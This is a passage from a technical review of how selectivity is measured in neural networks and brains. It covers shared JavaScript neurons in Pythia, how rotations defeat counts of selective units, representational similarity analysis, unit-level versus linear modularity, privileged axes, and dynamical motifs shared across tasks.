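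The shared neurons also became more selective. Dravid and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output weights aligned with the words in the model's vocabulary, and whether the strongest alignments were concentrated on a few words. This concentration increased with model size among the shared neurons and stayed near zero among the rest. Neurons with clean responses are probably easier to match between models, so some difference between the two groups is expected, but the growth of that difference with model size is more informative.

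Their explanation treats selectivity as a limited resource. A model has more features to represent than neurons, so most neurons must mix several features. Let s be how cleanly some neuron isolates a given feature, and let the importance of the feature ranked r fall as r^(−β), with β > 1. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance multiplied by log(1 + s), so each further increase in s adds less benefit than the one before. The sum of s over all features has an upper limit proportional to N.

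The best allocation divides the budget so that a little more isolation would bring the same benefit for every feature that receives any, which makes 1 + s proportional to importance for those features. Features beyond a certain rank receive nothing and stay mixed. As N grows, this cutoff rank rises in proportion to N^(1/β), and the features already within it become less mixed. The observed values of α correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The theory therefore accounts for both trends, though Dravid and colleagues did not derive it from how training changes the weights.

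The share of selective neurons can thus fall while the neurons that remain selective become more sharply selective. Comparing percentages between a small model and a large one would not show this.

Shared neurons in larger models also responded more often to specialised text. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each shared neuron in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. As model size increased, code and mathematics made up a larger share of these passages relative to how often they appeared in the text, while the share of general prose and conversation fell.

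One shared neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was selective for JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They scored the selection with F1, which combines the fraction of chosen functions that were JavaScript with the fraction of JavaScript functions that were chosen, and has a maximum of 1. They then trained a GPT-2 model further on the chosen functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (lower perplexity means better prediction).

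| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| JavaScript neuron not shared between models | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The second neuron's strongest responses in general text had also suggested that it responded to JavaScript. On the code collection, it responded to web programming more broadly and was hardly better than chance at finding JavaScript. The shared neuron passed this harder test, but the researchers used it only as a detector and did not remove it, so it is still unknown whether Pythia needs it to predict JavaScript.

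## What a count of selective units says about the whole population

The blob network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so the same signals can be spread over the units in many ways without changing which sums are possible. But depending on how the signals are spread, all of the units can be selective, or some, or none.

### Rotating two selective units

Suppose a network solves the blob task with two hidden units. The first carries a signal a, which is x + 2 under cue A and zero under cue B. The second carries a signal b, which is zero under cue A and y + 2 under cue B. Both units are task-selective by the silence criterion and the regression criterion, and the output a + b − 2 is correct under both cues. Now replace them with two units that carry mixtures:

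v₁ = (a + b)/√2 and v₂ = (a − b)/√2

| Blob and cue | a | b | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = −1, cue A | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| x = 2, y = −1, cue B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| x = −1, y = 2, cue A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x = −1, y = 2, cue B | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | −2.83 |

Both new units respond under both cues and follow the relevant feature of each task equally strongly. Neither is task-selective by either criterion, and both have a fractional task variance of zero.

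Yet the population carries exactly what it did before. The new values are the old ones measured on axes turned by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped. The first two rows are √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 apart on the old axes and √(2.12² + 3.54²) = 4.12 apart on the new ones, and the same holds for every other pair. Weighted sums survive too, because for any weights p and q

pa + qb = ((p + q)/√2)·v₁ + ((p − q)/√2)·v₂

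The correct output is now √2·v₁ − 2. Setting v₂ to zero therefore changes no answers, while setting v₁ to zero ruins both tasks. Removing one unit at a time would show no double dissociation. But the two tasks are still separable, since a = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Setting that combination to zero, while keeping (v₁ − v₂)/√2 unchanged, stops the network from doing task A without affecting task B.

After a turn of only 5 degrees, each unit carries a trace of the other task's signal, so the silence criterion counts neither unit as selective. Fractional task variance changes more gradually. If the two signals have equal variance, its magnitude after a turn of θ is cos 2θ, which is 0.98 at 5 degrees and 0.5 at 30 degrees.

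### Comparing distances instead of units

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances between the population's activity for different inputs. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so researchers can study the geometry without choosing axes. They usually do this with representational similarity analysis. In the blob network, the researcher records the activity of all 100 hidden units in each of the 50 conditions, calculates the distance between every pair of conditions (1,225 pairs), and checks which model best predicts those distances.

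Four models are useful for the blob task. The grid model keeps each blob at its position (x, y) under both cues. The orthogonal model keeps only the relevant feature and gives each task its own axis, so a blob is at (x, 0) under cue A and (0, y) under cue B. The parallel model puts the correct answers for both tasks on the same axis, and the diagonal model puts every blob at (x + y)/2 under both cues. The table gives the distances that simple versions of these models predict, leaving out any constant separation between the two cues.

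| Pair of conditions | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A, x changes from −2 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cue A, y changes from −2 to 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blob at x = 2, y = 2, cue A and cue B | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blob at x = 2, y = −2, cue A and cue B | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 0 |

Flesch and colleagues fitted the first three models to their trained networks in 2022. The grid model fitted best in the lazy regime, the orthogonal model fitted best in the rich regime, and the parallel model fitted worse than both in each. They also fitted a flexible model that could shrink the irrelevant feature, rotate the two tasks' axes towards each other, and move the tasks apart. The irrelevant feature shrank more in rich networks than in lazy ones. The estimated rotation was close to zero in both regimes, so the networks had not converted the two features into a common response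 axis.

The diagonal model was one of seven fitted to the human brain scans. Only the orthogonal model fitted significantly in the prefrontal, cingulate and parietal regions, while a model based on branch density alone fitted best in early visual cortex. Classifiers trained to decode a feature when it was relevant could still decode it in visual cortex when it was irrelevant, but not reliably in the other regions. The prefrontal result was significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028) but not after, so some irrelevant information may remain there.

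Counting selective units and measuring the geometry of the population's activity can give opposite results. In the four-unit network used earlier to compare the silence and regression criteria, all four units are task-selective by the silence criterion, and the two active under cue A have activities x + y + 4 and x − y + 4. But under cue A, moving the blob four steps along y changes the population's activity by 5.7, exactly as much as moving it four steps along x, so the irrelevant feature has not shrunk at all. In the rotated pair, no unit is selective, yet the irrelevant feature has no effect on the population's activity.

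Distances are identical for the original pair and the rotated pair, so similarity analysis cannot predict that removing one unit would stop a single task in the original network but both or neither in the rotated one. Distances also give most weight to whatever makes activity vary most. *Representation Biases* argues that variance is a poor guide to importance, and notes that linear features dominate the representations of language models even though the models weakly represent many nonlinear ones. A weak signal that the output depends on may barely affect how well any model fits the activity.

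### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts of the population that may not coincide with groups of units. They transform the hidden activity h with a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for each task and a remainder:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Three levels of modularity follow from how freely Q may mix the units:

- At the unit level, Q may only reorder the units, so each block is a group of whole units.
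- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activity, which preserves all distances.
- At the linear level, Q may also stretch and shear the activity, as long as the largest stretch is not too many times the smallest.

Each level includes the one before it. The third level is needed when the two signals are not at right angles. If one unit carries a + b and another carries b, no rotation puts a and b on separate axes, but subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's recovers a. The limit on stretching matters because if the second unit carried only 0.01b, the map would have to multiply its activity, including any noise, by 100.

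For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learn Q by training two linear readouts at the same time. One is trained to give the correct answers for task A from z_A, and the other those for task B from z_B. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step they transform the activity, set one task's block to zero, transform it back and let the network continue.

They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with negative results set to zero. For example, in networks that judged either motion or colour, removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 0.364 for motion and 0.036 for colour. Removing the colour block lowered it by 0.314 for colour and 0.026 for motion. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because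 accuracy started at 87% and guessing gives 50%.

### Where counting units gives the wrong answer

The main comparison used the networks trained on 11 tasks. In these networks, 74% of softplus units but only 30% of tanh units were specialised for one of two unrelated tasks. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli.

| What Q may do | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
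|---|---|---|
| Reorder units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The 30% count is misleading in both directions for the tanh networks. It overstates the selective damage done by removing the specialised units, because the unintended losses cancelled the intended ones. A more thorough search for the best groups of units raised the index only to 0.08. The count also understates how separable the two tasks are, since they can be separated fairly well after a rotation.

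In the softplus column, the linear map found by the search has a lower index than the rotation. The best linear map cannot do worse than the best rotation, because every rotation is also an allowed linear map. The search evidently does not always find the best decomposition, so a low index is weaker evidence than a high one.

In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh units, reordering and rotating both gave an index near zero, and only the linear map separated the tasks. Removing the remainder block lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%, so both tasks also depended on activity outside their own blocks.

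Saha and colleagues used regression on the same networks to find the direction of activity that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance in the evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction, like a single unit, can therefore predict the evidence well without the network depending on it. This result does not directly discredit the axes that Mante and colleagues found in monkeys. Mante and colleagues regressed activity on the evidence, whereas Saha and colleagues regressed the evidence on activity, and the two procedures can give different directions.

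### Pictures and sentences

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues learned Q from pairs of matched examples. Two pictures might show the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. Two sentences might share a meaning but not a grammatical structure, or the reverse. Training pulled each pair together in the block for the property they shared.

To test the result on pictures, they took each of 10,000 new images and found its nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio in the table is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the scene block. The scene ratio is the equivalent for scenes, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, each score is the intended block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the intended block's accuracy, so zero means no separation. The vision model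 is Swin-Base, an image classifier, and the language model is GPT-2 XL.

| What Q may do | Style ratio | Scene ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Apply a bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The pattern held in most of the other vision models, but ResNets, an older type of image classifier, separated style poorly at every level. Pythia 410M, a smaller language model, already showed some separation between groups of units, with scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning.

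These results are weaker than those for recurrent networks. The paper's abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation, but the tests measured only which examples lay close together. The tests show that a linear map can separate the information, but not whether the models use the two parts independently. Paraphrases also tend to share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so the meaning block may partly track vocabulary.

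### What fitting alone could produce

A matrix Q for 256 units has 65,536 entries, so a flexible enough search might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues ran several controls, three of them on recurrent networks.

| Decomposition | Index |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, learned map | 0.261 |
| Motion and colour, random maps with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
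| Motion and colour, maps learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Pairs of tasks that share a computation, best result | 0.052 |

The random maps are an easy comparison, since a block chosen at random is unlikely to contain one task's signal and not the other's. Shuffled answers test the fitting procedure itself, but they leave the readouts nothing to learn. The third control is the most convincing. One of its pairs was the same comparison with and without a delay, and both readouts had real answers to learn. The procedure still failed to separate the two tasks, even though the researchers reported the best index over all the settings they tried for the linear map.

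Vision models gave similar results. Shuffling the labels removed the separation between scene and style. The method also did not separate the exact content of a picture from the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit.

None of these controls uses an untrained vision or language model, so part of the separation may have existed before training. The limit on stretching was also loose for some of the vision maps, which stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

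### Why the unit axes are not arbitrary

Rotation is harmless only if everything that follows is a weighted sum. An activation function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the unit axes. It turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the same inputs by the formula for v₁ and v₂, they become (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), with the negative value still present. Gating depends on setting negative values to zero, so an arbitrary rotation of the units' inputs would disrupt it.

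*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network encourages features to line up with single units. It adds that they often don't, and the tanh networks are an example. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the activation function matters. It tested new activation functions that favoured directions other than the unit axes, and after training, activity clustered around those directions instead.

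In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether alignment with particular axes helps performance. They trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards those axes were more accurate. But the reference network presumably had useful features as well as useful axes, and pushing a layer away from it may have damaged both.

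Independent systems also have more similar axes than chance would predict, which is evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across brains, across networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

The effect is much smaller in language models. For each of 12 models, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026) matched each unit in a target system to the model unit whose responses correlated with it best. They measured the correlation on new sentences, then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the model's activity.

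| Target | Correlation, original units | Correlation, after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units in other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original units did better in all 12 cases for each target, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But most of the correlation remained after the rotation, and the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find beat the original units in every case. They call the axes partially canonical. They report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain. A count of selective units should therefore be more informative there than in a language model.

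The units in this study were outputs of transformer blocks, the same kind of unit that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed to disrupt language. No activation function acts on these values one by one, so the ReLU argument does not explain why their axes are privileged. Training evidently contributes, because the advantage of the original axes in Pythia models was 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 afterwards. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

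### Computations shared between tasks

Selectivity for tasks may also be the wrong thing to look for in a unit. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied recurrent networks trained on up to 15 tasks. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points, for example, can store a direction, because the activity stays at whichever point on the ring it has reached. Driscoll and colleagues call a recurring arrangement of fixed points, together with the computation it performs, a dynamical motif.

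In one experiment, a network had to remember a direction and then respond either in that direction or in the opposite one. Driscoll and colleagues changed the task input in small steps from one task's setting to the other's and located the fixed points at each step. The ring of fixed points moved smoothly and never disappeared, so they concluded that both tasks used the same memory. This test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't, because a motif that breaks up along one path between the two settings might persist along another.

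In the networks trained on 15 tasks, clusters of units matched these shared computations, much as in the earlier networks trained on 20 tasks. Removing a cluster involved in delayed responses reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Tanh networks had similar clusters, but these did not align with the unit axes, which fits the later results of Saha and colleagues.

Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference to a penalty on activity combined with units that cannot be negative. Computations that might interfere with each other need directions at right angles. Two patterns of activity are at right angles when their unit-by-unit products add up to zero. If no value can be negative, every product must be zero, so the two patterns cannot share an active unit. Tanh units can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though they share both units.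 Positivity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks of rectified tanh units, which are also never negative, formed few clusters.

Shared motifs also let a network perform a task without building anything new for it. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, responding in the opposite direction and remembering a direction. They then froze all the existing weights and trained only the input weights for a third task that combined the two. The networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had practised all 14 of the other tasks. Networks that had never practised responding in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly. A network could therefore perform the third task well with few or no units dedicated to it, and a low count would reflect reuse rather than a failure to specialise.

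Monkeys appear to reuse parts of their population activity in a similar way. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) describes monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. The same subspaces of neural activity represented the relevant information in several tasks, and each task engaged them differently.
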